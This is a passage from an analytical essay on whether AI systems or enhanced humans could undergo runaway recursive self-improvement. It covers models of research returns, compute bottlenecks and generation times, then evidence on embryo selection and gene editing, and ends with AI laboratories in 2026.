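Under this equation, a steep fall in research productivity doesn't rule out a runaway if the extra research effort produces enough improvement. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research. To make up for it, the industry had to increase its research effort by about the same factor, or a little over four doublings. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times. That makes r about 5, similar to Forethought's figures of 5 to 7 for computing power per dollar. If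 chips could have done all the research themselves, their improvement would have supplied far more than the required increase in effort. The hardware figures may be too high, though, because manufacturing experience and economies of scale also made chips cheaper.

The model describes an increase in the number of AI researchers, while each one's ability stays the same. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore calls it an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that looked more useful. But he thinks this leaves an important gap, because nobody has properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 under either definition, but the numbers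 are not interchangeable.)

### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles, so the record of human research provides some evidence.

Forethought's best data came from computer vision, the field that trains AI to recognise images. The research group Epoch AI measured how quickly the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system fell between 2012 and 2022. It measured research effort by counting researchers who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, ranging from 0.8 (5th percentile) to 2.4 (95th). Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5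 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Counting authors is a crude way to measure research. The average author may have become more or less skilled over the decade, and some authors contribute far more than others. Epoch also measured the computation needed to train a system, but the model uses the computation needed to run one, which determines how many AI researchers a computer can run. OpenAI found that the two fell at similar rates for image recognition, so the difference may not matter much.

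Eth and Davidson raised the estimate because some improvements come after the main training and multiply its gains, and because the data leave out improvements that let AI do new things rather than do old things more efficiently. They thought each of these factors might multiply r by up to two, which brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of computers, while the model keeps that supply fixed.

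These adjustments are much less certain than the data. Nobody measured any of them, and an error of a factor of two in either direction is enough to change whether the loop accelerates or slows down. The final range extends well above and below 1, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the loop accelerates. Forethought put the chance of a runaway from software alone at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI could do all the research, hardware stayed fixed and society didn't intervene.

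A fixed stock of computers can do only so much, however good its software, so r must eventually fall to zero. How far a runaway would go depends on the level of ability at which r drops below 1, which could be slightly or far above human level.

### Does scarce computing power block the loop?

AI researchers can think of new ideas quickly, but they still have to test them, and large experiments need a lot of computing power. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the supply of computers stayed the same, most of the researchers might be waiting for results.

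*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), describes how to calculate the size of this effect. If a company spends its money efficiently, each input's share of the research budget equals its share of the contribution to research. Suppose that labour and experiments each take half the budget. Then 1% more labour with the same computers adds only about 0.5% to the research effort. An r of 1.4, measured while both inputs were growing together, would fall to 0.7 if only labour grew, and growth would slow down instead of accelerating.

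That calculation assumes the shares stay the same. If labour can't easily replace experiments, its contribution shrinks as it becomes more plentiful, and in the extreme case a thousand extra researchers achieve nothing without more computers. The bottleneck is much milder if labour can replace experiments, for example through better theory. The dispute is therefore about how easily labour can replace experiments.

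Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power to see how much each helps. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

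Eth and Davidson gave several reasons why AI researchers could work around the shortage of computing power. More efficient software lets each experiment use less computing power, so the same computers can run more of them. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Because AI researchers don't tire, they could also design experiments more carefully, check them for mistakes before running them, and stop them as soon as the result is clear.

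The first of these reasons applies only if experiments can stay the same size. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current system, and developers use every efficiency gain to build larger systems, experiments never get cheaper.

A deeper problem is that many algorithms may work well only at large scale. Forethought raised this possibility, and later research made it more serious. If so, past researchers kept finding easy improvements because each increase in computing power made new ones possible. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5-fold at small ones.

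In an extreme case, capability equals the training computing power T multiplied by the smaller of T and A, the quality of the algorithms. If T stays at 10 while A rises from 1 to 10, capability rises from 10 to 100. After that, better algorithms make no difference until T increases. If reality is anything like this, estimates of r from a period of rapidly growing computing power are of little use for predicting what would happen with a fixed supply.

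### Multiplying the links of the loop

Jones's equation has only one path from better software back to further improvement. Cunningham and colleagues allow for many paths by drawing the system as a network of arrows between variables. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the variable it points to when the variable it starts from rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one small elasticity can make the whole loop weak. If several loops lead back to the same variable, their strengths add.

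Their basic version has two loops. In the direct loop, existing methods make new ones easier or harder to find. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does better research. If the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, growth accelerates without any increase in outside inputs, such as people or computers. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

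For practical purposes they rearrange the condition as

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of AI capabilities to software efficiency) > 1

The first factor is r. In Jones's equation, the other two multiply to exactly 1 when L is proportional to A, because doubling efficiency then doubles research labour. If doubling efficiency raised research effort by only half a doubling, about 41%, r would have to be above 2 for the loop to accelerate.

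They make rough estimates of two of the factors. They put the returns to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Their very rough estimate for recent years is 9%. Gains of 15% per point, compounded over 4.5 points, roughly double research effort. This is the same threshold as in the toy model, where if the returns to research are 1, doubling the efficiency of AI must double the research that gets done.

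A loop that passes the test today may fail it later, because the links can weaken. Suppose training an AI takes two steps, each costing $50, and AI researchers can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement in that step cuts the total cost from $100 to $55, and a hundredfold improvement cuts it to $50.50. Overall efficiency can't double, however good the second step becomes. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect spurts to be common, since AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of its own training than others.

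The loop could also accelerate without much effect on anything else. The core loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, and these might grow much faster than the broader abilities that the economy needs. Chalmers's critics worried about this gap between design skill and other capacities, and someone would have to measure the link between the two separately.

Economic loops can add to the core loop. More capable AI brings in more money, which pays for more computers and data, which make AI more capable. A core loop with a strength of 0.8 would fade by itself, but another 0.3 from these economic loops would take the total above 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower, since building data centres takes longer than changing software.

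### Gain, difficulty and delay

A related model treats the problem more like an epidemic, which spreads when each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a "recursive reproduction number" as

R = χ × a / σ

The gain a is how much a small increase in AI capability would raise research productivity if none of the benefit were lost. The closure χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, integration and the training of the next system. This sense of "closed" differs from the earlier ones, because a loop in which humans check everything can have high closure if they check it efficiently. The difficulty σ is how much the same increase in capability lowers productivity because the remaining problems are harder.

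Suppose a step forward in capability could make research 12% more productive, but half of that benefit is lost. If the step also makes the remaining research 4% harder, R is 6/4, or 1.5, and small improvements lead to larger ones. If three-quarters of the benefit were lost, R would be 0.75, and the effect of each improvement would die away. With capability on a logarithmic scale and no benefit lost, R is λ/β, the same r as before.

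The fourth quantity is the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. In Burtsev's model, the delay doesn't affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast improvements can build on one another. Spending more on researchers and computers makes research faster, but a small lead can still grow by a factor of at most R in each cycle. With an R of 1.5 and a delay of six months, that is a factor of 2.25 a year. To exceed this limit, a company would have to shorten the delay or raise R.

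Burtsev worked through several scenarios with invented parameters, on a scale where 0 is present capability and 1 is the limit of the current approach to AI. He placed human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach human level and 96 to reach superintelligence. With weak feedback, R never reaches 1, yet superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier. With the strongest feedback he considered, human-level AI arrives after 4.5 years and superintelligence after 5. In all the scenarios, rising difficulty eventually slows progress, because it grows without bound as capability approaches 1, though a new approach to AI could move that limit.

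These dates aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured the gain or the difficulty. The weak-feedback scenario is mainly useful for showing that R = 1 doesn't separate important loops from unimportant ones, since a loop that never runs away can still bring a major change forward by decades.

In his model, whether a loop accelerates also depends on what is counted as part of it. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's published work. Neither would run away alone, but together they have an R of 1.1, so someone who tested each laboratory separately would miss the acceleration.

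### Why a blow-up needs shrinking generations

The equation dy/dt = y² assumes that every tiny improvement starts helping immediately. Real improvements arrive in steps, since a new AI model can't help with research until its training is finished. Ord calls the time each cycle of the loop takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity in finite time.

Suppose each generation in a loop adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. If a generation takes 20 years, about as long as in humans, the fifth step finishes after 100 years. A continuous equation with the same returns, dA/dt = A²/20, reaches infinity after 20 years, when the stepwise version has just reached 2. The stepwise version eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite at every date, because only finitely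 many generations fit into any finite period and each one adds a finite amount.

To reach infinity, then, a loop must complete infinitely many generations in a limited time. Ord proves that a stepwise process blows up at a definite date if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up to an infinite total.

If ability doubles every 20 years, the first condition fails and growth is exponential. If the doublings take 20 years, then 10, then 5 and so on, infinitely many fit into 40 years and there is a blow-up, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. There is no blow-up if the doubling time approaches zero too slowly. For example, if the doublings take 20 years, 10, 6.7, 5 and so on, each equal to 20 divided by its place in the series, the hundredth ends after about 104 years, and the total time grows without limit.

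The second condition is easy to meet. Ability doesn't have to double each generation, because adding 1 each time also gives an infinite total. A loop with tiny gains can therefore blow up if the gains have an infinite total and the generations shrink fast enough. If the generations stay the same length or shrink too slowly, the loop can't blow up, even with enormous gains.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the loop with 20-year generations, the step from 1,806 to more than three million is nearly eleven doublings in 20 years, or about one every 1.8 years. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, but the generation time stays at 20 years, so the loop does not blow up.

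In the continuous model, any r above 1 leads to infinity at a definite date. Once we allow for generations, the same returns can produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord thinks this is more likely, because it seems very unlikely that anyone could shorten every important generation to almost nothing. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main training of an AI model takes months. A program can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but that loop changes so little of the system that it would probably soon run out of improvements.

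Eth and Davidson were more hopeful about shortening training. If each training run took 75% as long as the last, and the first took two months, any number of runs would fit into eight months. Developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger system. The arithmetic is right, but this schedule satisfies Ord's first condition only if runs can keep getting shorter forever, and he expects them to reach a minimum length.

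Growth could still be fast even if generations had a minimum length. If the shortest possible generation were a month and each one doubled ability, AI would improve about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord describes a plausible sequence in which AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, then levels off as AI approaches some limit on ability.

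### Recognising acceleration from measurements

Suppose a company's AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the AI will be about 310 times as capable after a year. Such growth is faster than exponential, but as Ord points out, it never leads to a blow-up. Whether a blow-up would happen depends on how returns and generation times change at every higher level of capability, so measurements over a limited range can't confirm it or rule it out. But they provide some evidence, especially if they show how the returns are changing.

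Small errors also matter when the result is near the threshold. If r is really 0.95, an estimate of 1.05 gets the long-run direction wrong, and the available estimates are far less precise than that. Burtsev adds that a loop barely past the threshold looks much like ordinary progress at first, while a company that spends heavily can make rapid progress even if its loop is below the threshold. A steep benchmark curve alone therefore doesn't show whether a loop has passed the threshold.

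Whether a loop appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so people can look at the same systems and disagree about whether AI is accelerating. Ord shows that taking the logarithm would not remove a real blow-up, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale can remove it. If a system's reliability rises from 90% to 99% and then 99.9%, the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 and then 1,000. At perfect reliability that number is infinite, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

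Generation time is easy to measure because it is elapsed time. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report how long their generations take, especially the main stages of training. If those times stopped falling, growth might still be very fast, but the most extreme form of runaway would become much less likely.

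## Applying the test to enhanced humans

Drugs, training, brain implants, embryo selection and gene editing might all raise human intelligence. Whether any of them could lead to runaway self-improvement depends on what it changes, who makes the change, and whether the enhanced person could make the next change. The gains below are in IQ points. Test designers scale IQ to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. IQ is an imperfect guide to research ability, but nearly everyone in this debate uses it.

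### Drugs, nutrition and training

A cognitive enhancement drug changes the brain's chemistry but not its design. Chemists who took it could look for a better drug, which creates a weak feedback loop. Bostrom once imagined a safe drug that improved everyone's thinking by 1%. People taking it would barely notice, but if the world's ten million scientists all took it, science would speed up as if it had 100,000 more of them. The search for the next drug would also go about 1% faster, which is far too little to start runaway self-improvement.

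Real drugs look unpromising too. Bostrom didn't expect much from them, according to *SRG 4*, the notes and comments of an online reading group on his book *Superintelligence*. The most hopeful guess in *SRG 4* is that creatine, a food supplement, might give ordinary people three points. Better nutrition and cleaner air have done more, mostly by supplying something missing or removing something harmful. One member of the group estimated that falling lead exposure added perhaps five points to American teenagers' scores between the late 1970s and early 1990s. After that, so little lead remained in their blood that removing more made hardly any difference.

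Average IQ test scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The gain over fifty years was about 15 points, more than embryo selection is likely to achieve in a generation, but no accelerating series of enhancements followed. The comparison is rough, since part of the gain may come from people getting better at taking tests. Still, it is some evidence that a more intelligent population doesn't automatically find ways to raise its intelligence further.

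Training changes what a brain knows and how it approaches problems, so it belongs to the cultural loop Baum described, which has never changed the brain's inherited "firmware".

### Brain implants

Of all the ways to enhance people, implants come closest to Yudkowsky's example of a closed loop, in which people with brain-computer interfaces design better interfaces. Unlike a brain, an implant has design files, which an engineer with the implant could edit. If the next improvement needed only new software and no surgery, one cycle of the loop might take weeks.

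The gains would probably be small, though. *Superintelligence* gives several reasons, which *SRG 4* summarises. Brain surgery is risky, and our eyes, ears and hands already move information in and out of the brain well enough that it would be hard for an implant to do better. The brain is also probably the bottleneck. A person reading a hard book is limited by how fast they can understand it, so sending the text straight to the visual cortex wouldn't help. People couldn't download knowledge from one another either, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

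These arguments apply to implants that only connect a brain to something else. An implant that did some of the thinking could avoid the bottleneck, and the more thinking it did, the more improving it would help. But by then its designers would be improving an AI attached to a person, while the person's neurons stayed the same.

### Choosing the best of several embryos

In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs from one couple, reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, and implants the embryo with the best polygenic score. This score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Researchers calculate those effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people, without having to know what any variant does in the brain.

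The gain depends on how much the embryos' scores vary and how many embryos there are to choose from. Brothers and sisters share much of their DNA, so the variance of their scores is only half that of the whole population. If the score accounts for a fraction R² of the differences in IQ between people, the expected gain is about

e(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here e(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve usually lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The first few embryos add the most because beating the best of a hundred is much harder than beating the best of two.

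*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Choosing the best of two embryos then gains 4.2 points on average, the best of ten 11.5, the best of a hundred 18.8 and the best of a thousand 24.3. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes 11.5 points as the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

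The embryos' scores would spread that widely only if the score explained half the variation in IQ. Real scores explain much less. In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a score that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ in a group of young Greek men. They paired people at random, simulated the couples' embryos, and found a gain of about 3 points from selecting among ten embryos. With five, which is typical of a real treatment cycle, the gain was about 2.5 points.

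A geneticist's essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates how accurate such scores could ever become. A large study of siblings found that common variants explain about 14% of the variation in IQ once the effects of growing up in different families are removed. These effects can make a score look accurate when comparing strangers, but they don't help choose between embryos with the same parents. With a perfect score based on common variants, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points.

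A company has since tested a newer score on more than 4,600 pairs of British siblings. Within families, the score's correlation with ability was about 0.36, or 0.45 after correcting for the unreliability of the short test the siblings took. The corrected figure implies a gain of about 7 points from choosing among ten embryos. The company has kept its method secret, so outsiders can't check how well the score predicts ability.

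| Score | Spread among siblings | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains 4.3% of variation | 2.2 points | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Explains 14% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Correlation of 0.45 within families | 4.8 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Assumed by Shulman and Bostrom | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The gains in the table were calculated from the formula, and the simulated gains were slightly lower. *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), whose author wants much larger gains, gives similar figures: 6 points from ten embryos, 10.5 from a hundred and 11.5 from two hundred. It concludes that nobody will make "superbabies" by adding embryos.

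Clinics would achieve less than this, because the best embryo often fails to implant or the pregnancy miscarries. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, estimates that such losses would reduce a theoretical gain of about 3 IQ points to between 0.4 and 0.7 with the best polygenic score of 2016.

Individual results would also vary widely. Karavani and colleagues calculated that even if a score captured everything that genes contribute, a child's IQ could still fall 13 to 19 points above or below the prediction. They also looked at real families with up to 20 grown children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families, even though scores for height are much more accurate than scores for IQ.

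Clinical evidence on polygenic screening is still limited. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the practice experimental and notes that most of the data come from models rather than children. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, published in September 2026, studied breast-cancer scores in families and embryos. Differences between the embryos were usually modest, and the researchers advise against using such scores on their own in routine care. The study provides no direct evidence about IQ, but scores for both traits have the same weakness within families.

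A child born from a selected embryo can't repeat the process on themselves. They could select among their own embryos thirty years later, and the gains might add up over generations. But the gains would add up in the same way if every parent had average ability and followed the clinic's ranking. For the loop to close, the selected children would have to become better at genetics or embryology and improve the selection method.

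That effect would be small at first. Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use embryo selection, because the treatment is unpleasant. If a tenth of children each gained 7 IQ points, the next generation's average would rise by 0.7 points, which the Flynn effect used to produce in a little over two years.

### Many generations in the laboratory

Iterated embryo selection would repeat the choice many times before any child is born. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing it in its present form, in 2009. He and Bostrom later set out these steps:

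1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn the cells into sperm and eggs, which would mature in six months or less.
3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would gain up to 65 IQ points, and ten rounds up to 130. Diminishing returns would keep the actual gains below these figures.

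*Superbabies Putting the Pieces Together* describes this as selective breeding, which has transformed many plants and animals. Nautilus' *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming* points out that broiler chickens have more than quadrupled in size since 1957, and that breeding has shifted some populations by as much as 30 standard deviations. It suggests that the same approach could raise human IQ above 1,000, but notes that such a number might be meaningless.

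But chicken breeders could weigh every generation before choosing the parents of the next. Iterated selection would rely on one score, based on data from people alive today, with no way to check between rounds whether the embryos were really getting more intelligent. The score consists largely of genetic markers that tend to be inherited with the variants that affect intelligence, and each reshuffling of the genes breaks some of those links. After ten rounds, the embryos might have gained much less intelligence than their scores suggested, and nobody could find out until the children were old enough to take a test.

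Iterated selection also doesn't exist yet. The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, and the median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first birth from such cells by 2033. Branwen thought iterated selection was more than ten years away and that developing the first embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million. At that price, a laboratory would probably have to sell the same few lines of embryos to many families, so parents would not be closely related to their children.

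The feedback loop closes only when the people who result from the laboratory rounds improve the method. The embryos in the intermediate rounds never do any research, so even a hundred rounds would add up to one very large one-off enhancement. Suppose that ten rounds take five years, the child takes 25 years to grow up and train, and their first important discovery takes another ten. One trip round the loop then takes 40 years. If the laboratory cut each round from six months to one month, the trip would still take nearly 36 years. By Ord's result on generation times, a loop with a minimum trip of this length could never reach infinity in finite time, however large the gains.

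### Gene editing

Selection can only choose among variants that the parents (or the original donors) already carry. Editing changes the DNA itself and could introduce a rare variant or one nobody has ever had, so it comes closer to redesign.

Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. A marker that predicts IQ may not affect it, but only sit near a variant that does. This doesn't matter in selection, because the embryo inherits the whole stretch of DNA, but changing the marker alone would be useless. To edit, geneticists have to find the variants that cause the difference, and they don't know most of them.

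Each edit would raise intelligence only slightly. *Embryo editing*, Branwen's companion page, cites a study of intelligence in which the variant with the largest effect was worth about half an IQ point. He observed that one such edit would match the realistic gain from embryo selection at the time, and that further edits could add to it. But every edit risks damaging the cell or changing the wrong piece of DNA, and the methods he reviewed couldn't safely make more than a few. He has since marked the page as obsolete and directed readers to a 2025 paper by Peter Visscher and colleagues on editing many variants at once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, but a large increase in intelligence would take hundreds of edits instead of one.

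Editing adults would make the loop much shorter, since a geneticist could take the treatment and be back at work within months. But the edits have to reach a large share of the brain's cells, and the immune system attacks the viruses that carry them. Many of the relevant genes probably also act while the brain is growing, so changing them in adulthood might be too late.

### The case for a biological intelligence explosion

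A member of the reading group rewrote Good's argument with people in place of machines, so that an ultraintelligent person produces even better people, and asked whether the argument still worked. Another member replied that it did, with the same caveats as the original.

*The biological intelligence explosion* describes a more practical version, in which genetic engineers use gene therapy to improve their own thinking, have better ideas about which genes to alter next, apply those ideas to themselves, and repeat the process. According to the essay, brains would reach a limit well before computers would, but that limit is far above present ability. Human brains evolved to economise on energy because food was scarce, whereas a modern person could easily eat enough to run a brain that uses more energy.

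A commenter replied that the problem is blood flow and heat, not calories. A brain that used ten times as much energy would need more blood than the heart pumps to the whole body at rest, and it would also have to get rid of the extra heat. The author accepted that this might rule out a tenfold increase. Smaller increases could still matter, and no living person has all the genetic variants known to help, so it must be possible to be somewhat cleverer than anyone so far.

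The analogy with Good's argument also fails because Good relied on humans having designed the first machine, while nobody designs a selected embryo. The clinic chooses it from a few candidates. Someone could be a far better designer than any geneticist alive and still be unable to design a better brain than their own, because no human has ever been close to being able to design a brain. The reading group raised a similar objection, that an ultraintelligent wasp might surpass every other wasp at everything and still have no idea how to build a greater mind.

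This makes the first enhanced person's existence weak evidence that a second round of redesign is feasible. It doesn't refute the argument, since better geneticists could still find better candidates.

### Yudkowsky's answer

During the 2008 debate, a commenter asked Yudkowsky whether a person who modified the genes that build brains would count as the same kind of recursion with a longer cycle. He answered that the returns would be slow because we understand little about how genes affect brains and because the brain is a messy starting point. The 18 years children take to grow up would slow progress further. He added that if the next generation had an average IQ of 140, the effect on society might be almost inconceivable, but it wouldn't be "the kind of feedback loop I'm talking about".

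The arithmetic supports him on the size of the effect. About one person in 740 now has an IQ above 145. If the average rose to 140 and the spread stayed the same, more than a third of people would. Science would surely go much faster, even if nobody raised the average again.

He was less clear about whether the loop is closed. If enhanced geneticists improve the genetics used to enhance the next generation, gains in ability feed back into the design of the brain, which is strong self-improvement by his own 2002 definition. His answer is better read as a claim that the loop would be weak and slow.

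The lack of insight matters less than he suggested for the first few gains, because a polygenic score works without any. It matters much more once the useful variants already in the population run out and someone has to invent new ones. Geneticists are still a long way from doing that, and they can't yet interpret some of the results they have. The essay on science fictions describes a study in which the direct effects of variants on children's IQ had a correlation of about −0.6 with their apparent effects through the family. Taken literally, this means that variants that directly raise a child's IQ tend to go with a home environment that lowers it. Nobody has a convincing explanation, and the result may be a statistical artefact.

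The delay is the more lasting of his reasons. Enhanced geneticists might fail less often, or find early signs in an infant's brain that predict adult ability. But they couldn't make childhood much shorter, and few parents would want them to.

### Caplan's objection

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that intelligence improves itself at all. In a post on Econlib (2013), he pointed out that people with high IQs don't get smarter as adults. Even those who devote their lives to studying intelligence don't, and he asked, "If they can't do it, who can?" He also argued that self-reinforcing processes in the real world always level off eventually.

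The second argument shows only that there is a ceiling, which, as one reader replied, might be far above anything we'd regard as reasonable. The first is more interesting, and readers gave contradictory replies to it. Some said clever people do improve themselves, by learning how to study, using better tools or drinking less. Others said clever people can't improve themselves because they can't change how their brains work, whereas a machine could change its own source code. A later commenter, Stephen Diamond, noticed the disagreement and thought Caplan had refuted the first group.

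Both groups can be right, because the first is talking about skills and tools and the second about the brain's underlying machinery. Caplan's evidence shows that being clever isn't enough to improve that machinery.

Caplan's evidence doesn't show why the people he observed failed at self-improvement. They may have lacked only access to their own design, or they may also have lacked the understanding to improve it. If they lacked only access, providing it would solve the problem. Otherwise, access would achieve nothing until they learned more about how their minds work. None of them had access, so we can't infer from their failure what they would have done with it.

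The best available evidence comes from cases where people have some access. People do use it when they have it. Parents protect their children from lead and iodine deficiency, and some choose egg or sperm donors for intelligence, as another of Caplan's readers mentioned. But geneticists can now read an embryo's whole genome and alter parts of it, and they can still offer only a few IQ points. At least for biology, lack of ability is therefore a real obstacle too. A tool that could safely rewrite any gene in an adult brain would solve the problem of access but leave most of the problem of ability.

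Caplan's objection is therefore weak against an intelligence explosion in machines and fairly strong against a biological one, for a reason he didn't give. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should have to say which obstacle it removes.

### A loop that closes in machines

A human enhancement could still lead to runaway self-improvement even if it is never repeated. Bostrom expected biological enhancement to eventually succeed through gradual progress in existing methods, and thought the enhanced people would speed up science in general, including research on AI. Machines have much more room to improve than brains, so he concluded that most routes to superintelligence probably end in machines, even if people get smarter first.

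A commenter on *The biological intelligence explosion* described a scenario in which a person with at most moderate enhancement decides that building an AI from scratch would be easier than pushing biology any further. The AI then improves itself "at computer speeds". In this scenario the enhancement happens only once, and the biological loop hardly matters because the runaway loop doesn't involve a human brain.

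How much difference the enhancement makes depends on when it arrives. Suppose AI that can improve itself is 30 years away at the present pace, and enhanced researchers start work in 20 years and double the pace. The remaining ten years of research then take five, and the AI arrives after 25 years. If the AI were only 15 years away, children selected as embryos would still be at school when it arrived. Drugs and implants for adults could help sooner, but their gains so far look much smaller.

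Some people who worry about AI favour human enhancement because it is slow. A generation of twenty years or more gives doctors time to notice side effects and governments time to stop. The essay on the biological explosion adds that the brain's limits would restrain the process, and that enhanced humans would be easier to understand than an AI because they would start with something like human values. One member of the reading group hoped that much cleverer people could solve the problems that threaten humanity's survival, including the dangers of AI. Another replied that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas.

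Human values are only partly reassuring, because people who hold them have often done terrible things with power. The essay concedes that nobody has access to a person's source code, so any control would have to come from regulating the enhancement process from outside. That is cruder than designing a mind from the beginning, though nobody has yet shown that they can reliably design an AI's values.

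The argument from slowness also fails if the indirect route works. Each human generation may take decades, but a single enhanced generation could build machines whose generations take months. Human enhancement is a slow alternative only while something else holds AI back. A person born from an embryo selected in late 2026 would finish a doctorate in about 2053, so relying on such people to make AI safe would require delaying the most dangerous AI until then.

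## Applying the test to AI research in 2026

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train their successors, so part of the loop that Good imagined already exists. But this loop involves laboratories of people, models, chips and experiments, and doesn't look much like a single program rewriting itself. Whether it could lead to runaway self-improvement depends on how much the models speed up the laboratory's work, and on how much of that work still takes as long as before.

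### Where to draw the boundary

A single model, considered on its own, has hardly any feedback loop. Its weights usually stay fixed while people use it. It can revise its answers or edit its tools, but it can't redesign itself.

Drawing the boundary around the whole laboratory changes the answer. The improver then consists of researchers, models, chips and experiments, and each new model replaces an old one inside it. For example, Claude, the model family made by the AI company Anthropic, helps to write the code that trains the next Claude, which then takes over the work. Intel's chips ran simulations for its engineers but didn't decide what to try next. In an AI laboratory, the models do some of that thinking, and their design changes with each generation, while the researchers' brains stay the same. So by Yudkowsky's 2002 definition, the laboratory's self-improvement is strong to the extent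 that models do the research and weak to the extent that people do.

People disagree about whether this counts as recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues found that people use the term in several senses. The broadest covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost everything people have ever made. Others reserve the term for feedback that makes progress accelerate. The narrowest sense comes from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who use the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. They write that "we are not there yet".

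Chen and colleagues instead classify loops by how much people review. A person may review each change, an automatic test may judge the changes while people only audit the results, or, in a fully closed loop, nobody reviews anything. Nearly all of the papers in their survey belong to the second group. They also call self-improvement "bounded" if the test of what counts as better is fixed and comes from outside, and "open-ended" only if the system can change the test too. A laboratory that ran without people but pursued a fixed benchmark would therefore count as recursive under Favaro and Clark's definition but only as bounded under Chen and colleagues'.

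The definition based on full automation is a poor guide to whether progress will run away. Full automation isn't enough for acceleration, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. It isn't necessary either. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, which anyone waiting for full automation could miss.

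### Software, chip design and chip factories

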